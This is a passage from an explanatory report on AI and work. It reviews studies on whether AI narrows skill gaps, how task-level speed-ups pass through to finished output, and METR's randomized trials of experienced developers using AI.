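If *B* is 3 and *C* is 1, AI helps only people who use it well more than a quarter of the time. The table assumes that *k* rises with skill.

| | Weak worker | Average worker | Strong worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Gain from a finished answer worth 6 | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| Share of raw material used well | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Gain from raw material | −0.2 | +1.0 | +2.2 |

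The gap between the weak and the strong worker shrinks from 4 points to 1 when the AI gives them a finished answer, but widens to 6.4 when it gives them raw material.

But *k* may have little to do with *h*, since someone can be bad at a task and good at questioning a chatbot. In that case AI leaves the old gap about as wide as before and opens a new one between people who use AI well and people who don't.

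Most jobs also combine several tasks. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, analyze workers who do each task themselves or delegate it to a machine. In many of their cases, inequality first falls as the technology improves and then rises.

An AI that closes the gap between two workers can, if it improves, open a new gap in the other direction. For example, an all-rounder scores 5 at analysis and 5 at writing, while a specialist scores 7 at analysis and 1 at writing, so their totals are 10 and 8. The AI can only write, and each worker uses it only if it writes better than they do. An AI that writes at level 3 raises the specialist's total to 10, equal to the all-rounder's. An AI that writes at level 6 raises the all-rounder to 11 and the specialist to 13. A trial of the weaker AI would find the two workers equal, but would not show that a better AI would put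 the specialist ahead.

Whether AI narrows or widens the gap between workers depends on whether the people who are better at one skill are also better at the others. If the better analyst had also been the better writer, improvements in the AI's writing could only have narrowed the gap. Benzell and Myers therefore warn against assuming that the pattern in today's experiments will continue as AI improves.

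### Ceilings and lucky first scores

A grading scale can make lower-scoring workers appear to gain more from AI even when it helps everyone equally. If AI makes everyone's work three points better on a 10-point scale, a 4 becomes a 7, but a 9 can only become a 10. Researchers can check for this by counting how many people with AI reach the top score. If few do, the scale's upper limit can't explain much of the difference in gains.

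The problem that came up with the writers and support agents, that people can have a good or bad day on the first test, is harder to spot. It causes what statisticians call regression to the mean. If everyone in a group has a true skill level of 5 but scores 4 or 6 on any given day by chance, those who first scored 4 will average 5 the next time, an improvement of 25%, while those who first scored 6 will also average 5, a decline of 17%. The lower scorers catch up even though nobody's skill has changed and nobody has used AI.

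The consultant trial's best-known evidence that AI helps weaker performers more compares AI users' grades on the shoe tasks with their own grades on the earlier drink task, so it mixes the effect of AI with any change that would have happened without it. The Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that AI users in the lower half on the baseline drink task improved by 31%, while those in the upper half improved by 11%. The 2023 version of the study gave figures of 43% and 17%, which Cruces and colleagues still cite.

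Much of the narrowing of the gap between consultants would have happened without AI. Most of their early differences had faded by the shoe tasks. Across all three groups in the trial, a consultant who scored one point higher on the drink task scored only 0.17 points higher on the shoe tasks, after adjusting for access to AI and some personal characteristics.

The table shows a case where AI helps both halves equally. The later grades agree with the averages in the published article and with the 0.17 figure. The baseline grades are invented to reproduce the 31% and 11% figures.

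| | Baseline, no AI | Later, with AI | Change | Later, without AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 4.34 | 5.69 | +31% | 4.30 | +1.39 |
| Upper half | 5.27 | 5.85 | +11% | 4.46 | +1.39 |

In this example, the upper half's scores would have fallen by 0.8 points without AI, because some of its members had been lucky on the drink task. Part of AI's benefit offsets that fall, which the lower half did not have, so the upper half's visible improvement is small.

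The example doesn't prove that AI failed to narrow the gap between weaker and stronger consultants, because the 0.17 figure combines people with and without AI, and AI may itself have lowered it. The published article splits only the AI users by baseline grade. To find out whether AI narrowed the gap, researchers would have to split the control group too, then compare consultants with and without AI within each half. Luck on the first task would cancel out because it would affect both sides of each comparison equally. AI would have narrowed the gap if it added, say, 1.8 points in the lower half and 1.0 in the upper half, but not if it added 1.4 in each.

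The same comparison can be written as an equation:

score = β₀ + β₁ × upper half + β₂ × AI + β₃ × upper half × AI

"Upper half" and "AI" each equal 1 if the description fits the person and 0 otherwise. The effect of AI is β₂ in the lower half and β₂ + β₃ in the upper half, so a negative β₃ means that AI narrows the gap between them. Noy and Zhang made this kind of comparison for the writers, so their evidence is stronger than the figures of 31% and 11% for the consultants.

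### Where gaps narrowed

Cruces and colleagues designed their experiment around this equation, but compared more and less educated people instead of the upper and lower halves. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 people in Argentina aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further degree. The more educated group had studied beyond that point.

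Participants read an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store. The email came with a report containing text, a chart and a table, and participants had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.83, which narrowed the gap to 0.14. The confidence interval for the difference between the two gains runs from about 0.17 to 0.65, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The remaining gap could be anywhere from zero to about 0.3.

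Regression to the mean can't explain the result, because the researchers grouped people by education, not by their scores on a first test. The 10-point maximum may explain a little of it by hiding some of the more educated participants' gain. With AI, about 21% of them scored above 9.75, compared with 13% of the less educated. But most people in both groups scored well below the maximum.

The grading is another possible weakness, because an AI model graded the answers and might have rated AI-written text too highly. However, two economics students graded a tenth of the answers by hand, and their marks agreed closely with the model's.

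The share of people who found the root cause of the problem helps explain why AI narrowed the gap between the less and more educated. Without AI, 50% of the less educated and 65% of the more educated found it. With AI, 84% and 88% did. AI therefore reduced the share who missed the cause by about two thirds in both groups. The less educated gained more mainly because more of them would have missed it without AI.

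This is close to the finished-answer model, and so is the way people worked. The researchers had already loaded the boss's report into the assistant, so participants didn't have to decide which facts to give it. Of those who used the assistant, 64% pasted a complete block of its text into their reply. Among people who asked for help with most of the task, those who spent little time on the task scored as well as those who spent longer.

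Effort was related to results only on the later questions about the case, which everyone answered without AI. Among people who had relied heavily on the assistant, those who had spent longer on the task scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on these questions. Participants chose how long to spend, so those who spent longer may simply have been more conscientious.

Some of the remaining gap may come from how people used the assistant. The two groups sent it about the same number of messages, but more educated users gave it more detailed guidance on how to approach the problem and were less likely to paste in the full problem text. AI also did not even out the groups' speed. It saved the less educated group about a minute and the more educated group a minute and a half, a difference that could be due to chance.

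Brosch and colleagues found a different kind of levelling among apprentices. They gave IT tasks to 673 final-year apprentices at twelve German vocational schools and randomly assigned them to work with ChatGPT or without internet access, as in their official exams. One task was part of the apprentices' training. The other two deliberately went beyond it and required the skills of junior software or network engineers.

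AI raised the apprentices' scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, roughly doubling them. The gains tended to be larger on tasks where they did worst without AI, partly because AI led more of them to hand in an answer. For an apprentice who would otherwise submit nothing, *h* is zero and even a mediocre answer is a large gain. But the gain was largest on the task within the curriculum, so a task's distance from the apprentices' training did not determine the gain.

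Those results are about hard and easy tasks, so they don't establish that weaker apprentices caught up with stronger ones. The gains did not vary systematically with apprentices' education before their training. They were generally larger for apprentices whose self-rated AI skills were above the median, and the ability to use AI effectively mattered more than knowledge of how the technology works.

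*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a study of 791 employees at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, also concludes that AI helps less experienced staff catch up. In 2024, the employees spent a day developing ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Outside experts graded the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

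Some participants regularly developed new products in their jobs, and others seldom did. Working alone without AI, the two groups scored within 0.02 standard deviations of each other, so there was almost no gap for AI to narrow. With AI, individual scores rose by 0.43 standard deviations among those who regularly did this work and by 0.32 among the others. The more experienced group's larger gain is the opposite of the usual pattern, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

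The study's claim rests on another comparison, in which less experienced employees working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without AI that included at least one person who regularly developed products. AI seems to have given them some of what an experienced colleague would have provided. That could matter a lot to a company short of such colleagues, but AI could still have helped experienced employees just as much.

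At Procter & Gamble, AI narrowed the difference between the kinds of ideas research and commercial staff proposed. When people worked alone without AI, research staff leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards marketing ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Pairs, which always had one person from each group, also produced fewer proposals that leaned strongly one way when they used AI.

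Marsal and Perkowski's *Generative AI as Routine-Biased Technical Change?* (2025) reports a field experiment in central banking. Cruces and colleagues list it among the studies in which workers with low initial performance or little experience gained most. Economists call technology "routine-biased" when it mainly takes over routine tasks. AI is more likely to have a finished answer for such tasks, so the simple model would predict that it narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers on them.

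### Where stronger people gained more, or skill made no difference

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues tested an AI that gave business advice to entrepreneurs in Kenya. According to Cruces and colleagues, it had no significant effect on average revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained from it, while those who had been doing badly lost. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because it would make struggling businesses appear to recover.

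An average near zero can hide effects like these. With the earlier values of *B* and *C*, people who use 10% of the AI's material well lose 0.6 points and people who use 40% of it well gain 0.6. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average effect would be zero.

A chatbot can write a plan for a shop that graders would rate highly, but to profit from it, the owner has to pick out the advice that fits the local customers, find the money and carry it out. Good judgment probably helps with this, and may also be why some of the businesses were already successful. Other possible reasons are that struggling owners have harder problems or too little money to act on good advice.

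Cruces and colleagues also describe a study of a university debating competition in which stronger participants gained more from AI. In debating, too, a speaker who has a list of arguments still needs to choose among them and answer the other side.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that how much people gained from AI depended on their ability with AI, but not clearly on their ability at the task. Their participants were 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, whom they treat as stand-ins for people starting out in office jobs. The students had three days to learn how language models work, studying at least three hours a day. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The other could use anything except a language model, including textbooks, videos and other people.

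Everyone then took a multiple-choice exam, to which they could bring one page of notes. The students who had studied with ChatGPT averaged 56% and the others 48%. Students' grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not significantly change how much ChatGPT helped them. Students who were good at writing prompts and checking the answers benefited more. Beginners with this skill did particularly well with ChatGPT, while those without it gained much less.

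The exam makes this a test of the raw-material model, because the AI couldn't supply a finished answer. Students had to work out what to ask, notice bad explanations and remember the good ones. The result is also consistent with the larger gains among apprentices who rated their own AI skills highly.

The evidence has some serious weaknesses, though. Anand and Idan describe their measure of skill with AI inconsistently, saying in one place that students assessed themselves and in another that it was inferred from their behavior. Twenty people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and only nine from the group with it, which could distort any comparison between the groups. The study also did not find that prior knowledge mattered, but it had too few students to rule out an effect.

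Anand and Idan's control group also shows why before-and-after comparisons are unreliable. Among students who studied without ChatGPT, those who knew least at the start improved most. Anand and Idan attribute this to those students having more left to learn, and bad luck on the first test would add to the effect. If they had looked only at the ChatGPT group and found the same pattern, they might have credited it to the AI.

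Another part of the experiment suggests how a company could help the people who gain least. Some beginners received ChatGPT along with a map of the topics to study and a recommended order. They averaged 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for beginners who had ChatGPT alone, and their scores were less spread out. The map seemed most helpful to beginners who were least skilled with AI. Both results are only borderline significant. Making beginners study an extra hour each day did not help.

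### What decides the direction

How reliable the AI is on a task probably matters most. Suppose one worker is right 40% of the time alone and notices 20% of the AI's wrong answers, while another is right 80% of the time alone and notices 90% of them. Both accept every right answer, and both redo the task themselves whenever they notice a wrong one. If the AI is right in a share *r* of cases, the worker notices a share *d* of its errors, and *h* is now the worker's chance of being right alone, then

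share right with AI = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *d* × *h*

| AI right in | 90% of cases | 60% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker worker with AI (40% alone) | 91% | 63% | 36% | 17% |
| Stronger worker with AI (80% alone) | 97% | 89% | 80% | 75% |
| Gap in percentage points (40 alone) | 6 | 26 | 45 | 58 |

With a reliable AI, the weaker worker gains far more, because the AI makes few errors to notice and gets many tasks right that the weaker worker would have got wrong. When reliability is below about 38%, the gap between the two workers becomes wider than it was without AI, because the weaker worker accepts most of the wrong answers and the stronger one catches nearly all of them. A better model can therefore narrow the gap on a task where an earlier model widened it, even if the workers themselves haven't changed.

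The point at which less experienced workers stop gaining more from AI depends on how well people notice its errors. If an experienced and a less experienced worker both accepted the AI's answers without checking them, both would be exactly as accurate as the AI, and the gap between them would vanish even if the AI was usually wrong. The gap can therefore close because the better worker has become less accurate.

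AI may have misled newer consultants more than their colleagues on the brand case, but the published results don't show whether it did. Consultants with a year or less at the firm chose the correct brand about 12 percentage points less often than longer-serving colleagues, after adjusting for other differences. That figure combines people with and without AI.

It also matters whether the AI has the facts it needs. The assistant in Argentina had the whole report, but an entrepreneur in Kenya presumably had to know which facts about the business to mention, which is part of being good at the job. When experienced people know things that nobody has written down, they can give the AI better information and judge its answers better.

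Choosing badly among the AI's suggestions does less harm when all of them are decent. At Procter & Gamble, everyone produced five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. The ideas chosen by people with AI were still better on average, because AI had improved the whole set. A business that acts on bad advice has no similar gain to offset the poor choice.

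The strongest workers gain from a finished AI answer only if it is better than their own. AI may take much longer to produce such answers for people at the top of a difficult field, such as expert researchers, than it did for the writers and support agents. Until then, their gains depend on whether the AI produces useful raw material and how much time they need to sort through it.

Whether AI narrows the gap between workers also depends on who uses it. The experiment in Argentina put the assistant on participants' screens and taught them how to use it. Among those with access, 81% of the less educated participants used it, compared with 86% of the more educated. At work, people often decide for themselves whether to use AI, and *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* points out that early users are disproportionately men and people who are confident with technology. An assistant that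 would help the weakest employees most can still widen the gap in a company if it is the strongest who use it.

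## From faster tasks to more finished work

Most of the trials so far measured tasks that are only part of a job. Writing a press release is one step in a campaign, and listing shoe ideas is an early step in bringing a shoe to market. Pass-through is the share of a gain on single tasks that shows up in finished output. It can be low even when the gain on each task is real.

### How much a faster task speeds up a job

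Suppose AI makes some tasks *s* times as fast, and those tasks used to take a share *p* of the working time. The other tasks still take 1 − *p* of the old time, and the faster ones now take *p* ÷ *s*, so

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster. It also applies to people. The consultants who planned a shoe launch took 25.1% less time with GPT-4, which made them 1 ÷ 0.749, or about 1.34, times as fast. If such tasks fill half of a consultant's time, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.34), or about 1.14, times as fast. A 34% gain on the tasks becomes a 14% gain on the job, a pass-through of a little over 40%. Even an AI that did that half instantly would only double the consultant's speed.

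| Share of working time affected | 1.34 times as fast | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.29 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

An AI that doubles the speed of half the job therefore speeds up the whole job slightly more than one that does a quarter of it ten times as fast. For software, Dubach cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which writing and testing code takes 25% to 35% of the development process. He concludes that doubling the speed of coding improves the whole process by 15% to 25%. The formula gives slightly lower figures, 14% to 21%.

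The formula assumes that the rest of the job takes as long as before, but it may take longer if someone has to check what the AI wrote. If coding is 30% of the job and AI doubles coding speed, the gain disappears once the other 70% takes about 21% longer.

Inferring more finished work from faster tasks also assumes that people keep doing the same work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 about how AI had changed their jobs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* reports that staff now do work that was previously impractical. Measuring how fast people do their old work misses this added work. But a task that was not worth doing when it took a day is probably worth less than the tasks people did anyway, so counting finished tasks would overstate the benefit. Anthropic's staff also build the technology and get new models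 early, and the company acknowledges that the findings don't carry over directly to other organizations.

The formula also omits quality. The consultants produced better shoe plans and finished them faster, and a client may value the better plan more than an earlier delivery.

Finally, the formula assumes that working time can move freely between tasks. That is reasonable for one person, but often not for a team. If only one colleague may approve the programmers' changes and can check just 20 a week, writing 30 instead of 20 adds nothing to the finished product. Approval has become a bottleneck, and the extra changes must wait until someone else helps check them.

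### Less time on email, but the same meetings and documents

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that followed people's ordinary work instead of giving them test assignments. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers and randomly gave half of them Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs for email, documents and video meetings. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The researchers tracked what people did in these programs for six months, but not what they wrote.

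| | Average before | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on email | 11.65 | −1.29 |
| Email conversations replied to per week | 13.56 | −0.10 |
| Hours a week in video meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 |
| Documents completed per week (regular Word users) | 0.76 | +0.03 |

Only the change in email time is statistically significant. People answered about as many emails as before and spent less time doing it.

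Dillon and colleagues estimate that workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their email time. This assumes that occasional users saved no time. More than 90% of workers with access tried Copilot at least once, so if some occasional users also saved time, the saving for regular users may be smaller than estimated.

People used Copilot most in meetings, where it could summarize a discussion or list what people had agreed to do, yet meetings took as much time as before. The researchers think the more likely explanation is that shortening meetings takes coordination. Anyone can change how they deal with their own inbox, but shortening a weekly meeting requires everyone's agreement, and the typical worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. Meetings may instead have become more useful, so that people didn't want to shorten them, but the researchers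 found little change in the kinds of meetings people attended.

If that is right, people with more colleagues who had the tool should have changed their habits more. Dillon and colleagues found no significant difference, but the test was weak because even in the group with more access, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had the tool. Usage varied a lot between firms, from 6% of weeks to 75%, and a worker's firm predicted it better than the worker's industry or earlier habits. Training or management may explain this, but the researchers had no data on either.

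Workers with access also gained 1.4 hours a week of "concentration time". The researchers define this as blocks of at least half an hour without email during the working day, so it is partly the same saving counted another way. How people used those hours is unknown. Someone who spent them thinking harder about a contract would look no more productive in these data.

### Where the saved time goes, and whether pay rises

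Surveys can fill part of that gap. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

Chatbot users' answers implied that they saved about 3% of their working hours, ranging from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. These figures are low partly because many people did not use a chatbot every day. Saving 37.5 minutes on each day of use comes to 8% of working time for a daily user but less than 2% for someone who uses the chatbot once a week. Access to Copilot saved about as much as the 3% average, cutting time spent on email by 1.3 hours in a 40-hour week.

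Of the users who saved time, 85% said they spent some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or more leisure. Some of those tasks existed only because of AI. About 8% of users had taken on new kinds of work because of chatbots where employers had done nothing to promote them, and about 17% where employers had promoted them. Roughly a third of the new tasks involved checking AI output or making sure people used AI properly.

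A chatbot that saves one person time can also create work for another. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported that chatbots had created extra work for them, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of them. A study that measured only how quickly the students finished their essays would not count this extra work.

Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4% more if it did not. But they already earned more before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard found that pay and hours had since changed no differently for users than for non-users. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% after two years.

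That limit still leaves room for a small effect on pay. If people saved 3% of their time and their pay rose in proportion, the study would have detected the rise, but it could easily have missed one half as large. The stronger evidence is that even people who said they saved over an hour on each day of use had no detectable rise in pay. Among all users, 97.7% said chatbots had not affected their earnings. Fortune (2025), reporting on an earlier version of the study, gave an estimate that 3% to 7% of productivity gains had reached workers as higher pay.

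Pay is only an indirect measure of output, though. An employer could get more work from its staff without raising their pay, and Humlum and Vestergaard had no company revenue data from after 2022 to check whether this happened. Workers may also have overestimated the time they saved. The study is good evidence that chatbots had not noticeably changed pay or hours in Denmark by the end of 2024, but it doesn't show how much more the workers produced.

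### More code, longer reviews

Software is a better place to look for changes in output because companies record each stage of the work. A developer saves small changes, called commits, and bundles them into a pull request, which colleagues review before the changes go into the product.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used such records from 718 firms, covering January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Some firms had assistants that suggest code, and some had AI agents, which carry out longer programming tasks largely by themselves.

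| | Assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three increases from agents are statistically significant, but for assistants only the rise in commits is. To measure finished work, the researchers counted the tasks and projects that firms marked as complete in their planning software. Both counts rose slightly, but the increases could be due to chance. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. Taking the other estimates at face value, the percentage rise in output was at most 40% of the rise in lines of code, or about half of the rise in pull requests.

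The tasks might have become bigger, which would hide a real gain. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and the average prediction did not change. However, this check might not detect better software.

They attribute the low pass-through from agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. An AI agent can write code overnight, but a colleague still has to understand it before approving it. Data from the company Faros AI, which Dubach summarizes, suggest how large the effect might be. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose 91%. Those teams may have differed from others in more than their use of AI.

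The firms in Chen and Stratton's study were not randomly assigned to adopt AI either. The researchers argue that the date of adoption depended largely on how long legal and security approval took, which should have little to do with how fast a firm was growing. Review may also not be the only reason output rose so little. Jellyfish, the company that supplied the data, suggests that firms use AI mainly on low-risk work such as old bugs, and that engineers spend some of the saved time on more thorough testing.

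A second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed more than 100,000 individual developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It found the same pattern, with much larger effects. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

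| | Lines of code | Files changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times as many as without AI | 17.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues count only people who used the tools, while Chen and Stratton's averages include everyone at the firm. This is one reason the increases differ so much. Developers may also adopt an agent just as they start a busy project. The researchers tried to allow for this by matching people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks. As a check, they repeated the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI.

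Bottlenecks probably don't explain all of the drop from left to right, because lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. An AI may write 50 lines where a person would have written 20. The fall from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases is harder to explain this way, because a pull request is already a proposal to change the product.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, at 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human work. In a simple version of such a model, with code and human work both starting at 1 and counting equally,

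output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The time-share formula has a similar ceiling. In both cases, the part of the work that AI doesn't speed up eventually determines the total.

After software is released, people still have to use it. The number of new apps has grown quickly since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more slowly in Google's Play Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces the researchers studied. The additional apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them, but the data are not enough to tell which.

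### Whether companies need time to reorganize

Many economists would expect a delay. *Leading through the dip* retells the economic historian Paul David's account of how factories adopted electricity. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the same shafts and belts, and gained nothing. Productivity rose only after they rebuilt factories on a single storey, with a small motor at each workstation.

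While a company trains its staff and redesigns its processes, it bears the costs with little benefit at first, so its measured productivity stays flat or dips before it rises. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve. Some of the Danish results fit the early part of the curve. About a quarter of the new AI-related tasks there consisted of fitting chatbots into existing workflows, which should take less time once companies have done it.

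But output would also be low today if AI were never going to deliver much more, so the argument needs evidence from companies that have already reorganized. Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026), in *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, collected 51 examples of organizations using AI successfully. According to a summary by AI Native Landscape, the researchers interviewed people who had built the systems, for an hour each, between August 2025 and February 2026. Each system had been in use for at least three months and had produced a benefit the organization could quantify. MCPBundles' *Stanford Studied 51 Successful Enterprise AI Deployments* reports that in 77% of cases the hardest part was managing change, improving data or redesigning processes, not the technology.

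These interviews are good evidence that reorganizing is hard, and that some organizations have managed it and benefited. They are much weaker evidence that reorganizing caused the benefits, because the researchers selected only successes. Suppose 100 companies redesign their work around AI and 20 of them benefit. Interviews with those 20 would make redesign look reliable, although it failed for the other 80. The interviewees had also built the systems, so they had reason to see their own work as important.

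An experiment can avoid that problem. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes a field experiment on company performance by researchers at INSEAD and Harvard Business School. Nielsen considers it causal evidence that companies profit from AI more by finding where it can reorganize production than by improving prompts or widening access. If he is right, trials that simply hand out a chatbot underestimate what AI can do for a company that also changes its processes.

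A very large gain on one project can leave much of the work still to do. In PYMNTS's *AI Transforms Work Faster Than Companies Can Reorganize*, Ashe, the head of the lighting manufacturer Acuity, says that an engineering program that once required up to ten years took 30 days with AI agents. Acuity then had to redesign the rest of the workflow before it could get the full benefit.

In a Deloitte survey, 31% of organizations expected to rebuild at least half of their processes around AI agents within two years, and 74% within four. Companies often take longer than planned, and these figures don't show how much more a company will produce after the change.

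Better AI could reduce the need for reorganization by taking over some of the work that now causes delays, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that researchers expect this as models improve. The review bottleneck could ease or get worse, because fewer mistakes mean less review but more code means more to read. In the GitHub data, autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and all three kinds of tool together raised them by 30%. Newer tools have increased finished output, but by much less than they increased the amount of code.

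## Where AI helps and fails in software and AI research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomized trial to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, which can't be worked out from records of commits and releases. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Much of AI research is programming, so the developers' work is closer to it than writing a press release or planning a shoe launch.

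### Experienced developers were slower with AI

The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

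The study therefore randomized tasks instead of people, so the same developers worked both with and without AI. The developers defined each task before it was randomized, so nobody could make AI look productive by writing longer code or splitting one task into several.

The 246 tasks took two hours on average. The table shows how much people expected AI to change that time and how much it did.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
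|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured change | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in time runs from 2% to 39%.

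A plain comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown of 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty using the developers' forecasts. The developers made these forecasts before tasks were randomly assigned, and the forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. The developers could judge quite well which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about how AI would affect the time.

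They also reported their own working times. They thought AI was speeding them up, so any bias in those times would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one.

Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for answers (4% of their time), and reviewed or cleaned up the AI's output (9%). They were also idle slightly more. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

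Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew more about. That fits the pattern in other jobs, where the strongest workers gain only if the AI's answer is better than their own. Becker and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which developers using AI wrote a basic web server from scratch 56% faster. That task required no knowledge of an existing project, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs.

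Inexperience with Cursor could explain the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used it before. Those who had used it slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours, but these comparisons rest on a handful of people, so they are weak evidence against this explanation. The developers might also have used AI to do more thorough work. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they had AI, but those who said their tasks had grown slowed down less than the rest, and the quality of the code looked similar.

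The developers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up matters as much as the slowdown, because it shows that people can think AI is making them faster when it is making them slower. The developers never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Some also found working with AI less effort, and may have mistaken ease for speed.

### Developers who would not work without AI

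METR started a second trial in August 2025, when developers were beginning to use AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The 57 developers, ten of whom had also been in the first trial, did more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the 47 new developers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

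Neither result is statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One admitted avoiding any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Withholding even one such task can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each, with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours alone and two with AI. Doing all ten takes 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the nine ordinary tasks, even a perfectly randomized trial will show no saving, because randomization makes the comparison fair only for the tasks in the trial.

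Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the ones they finished would make work without AI look faster than it is, and so make the benefit of AI look smaller. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the speed-up.

The refusals do not prove a large speed-up. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers might also refuse to give up a tool that makes work more pleasant but no faster. Those in the first trial were keen on AI even while it was slowing them down.

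Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes. A developer can start an agent on one task and work on another until it finishes, and then has to decide which task to count that time toward. METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much.

METR repeated the experiment, but the repeat probably missed the people and tasks for which AI is most useful. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* wrongly says that METR couldn't repeat it because developers refused to take part.

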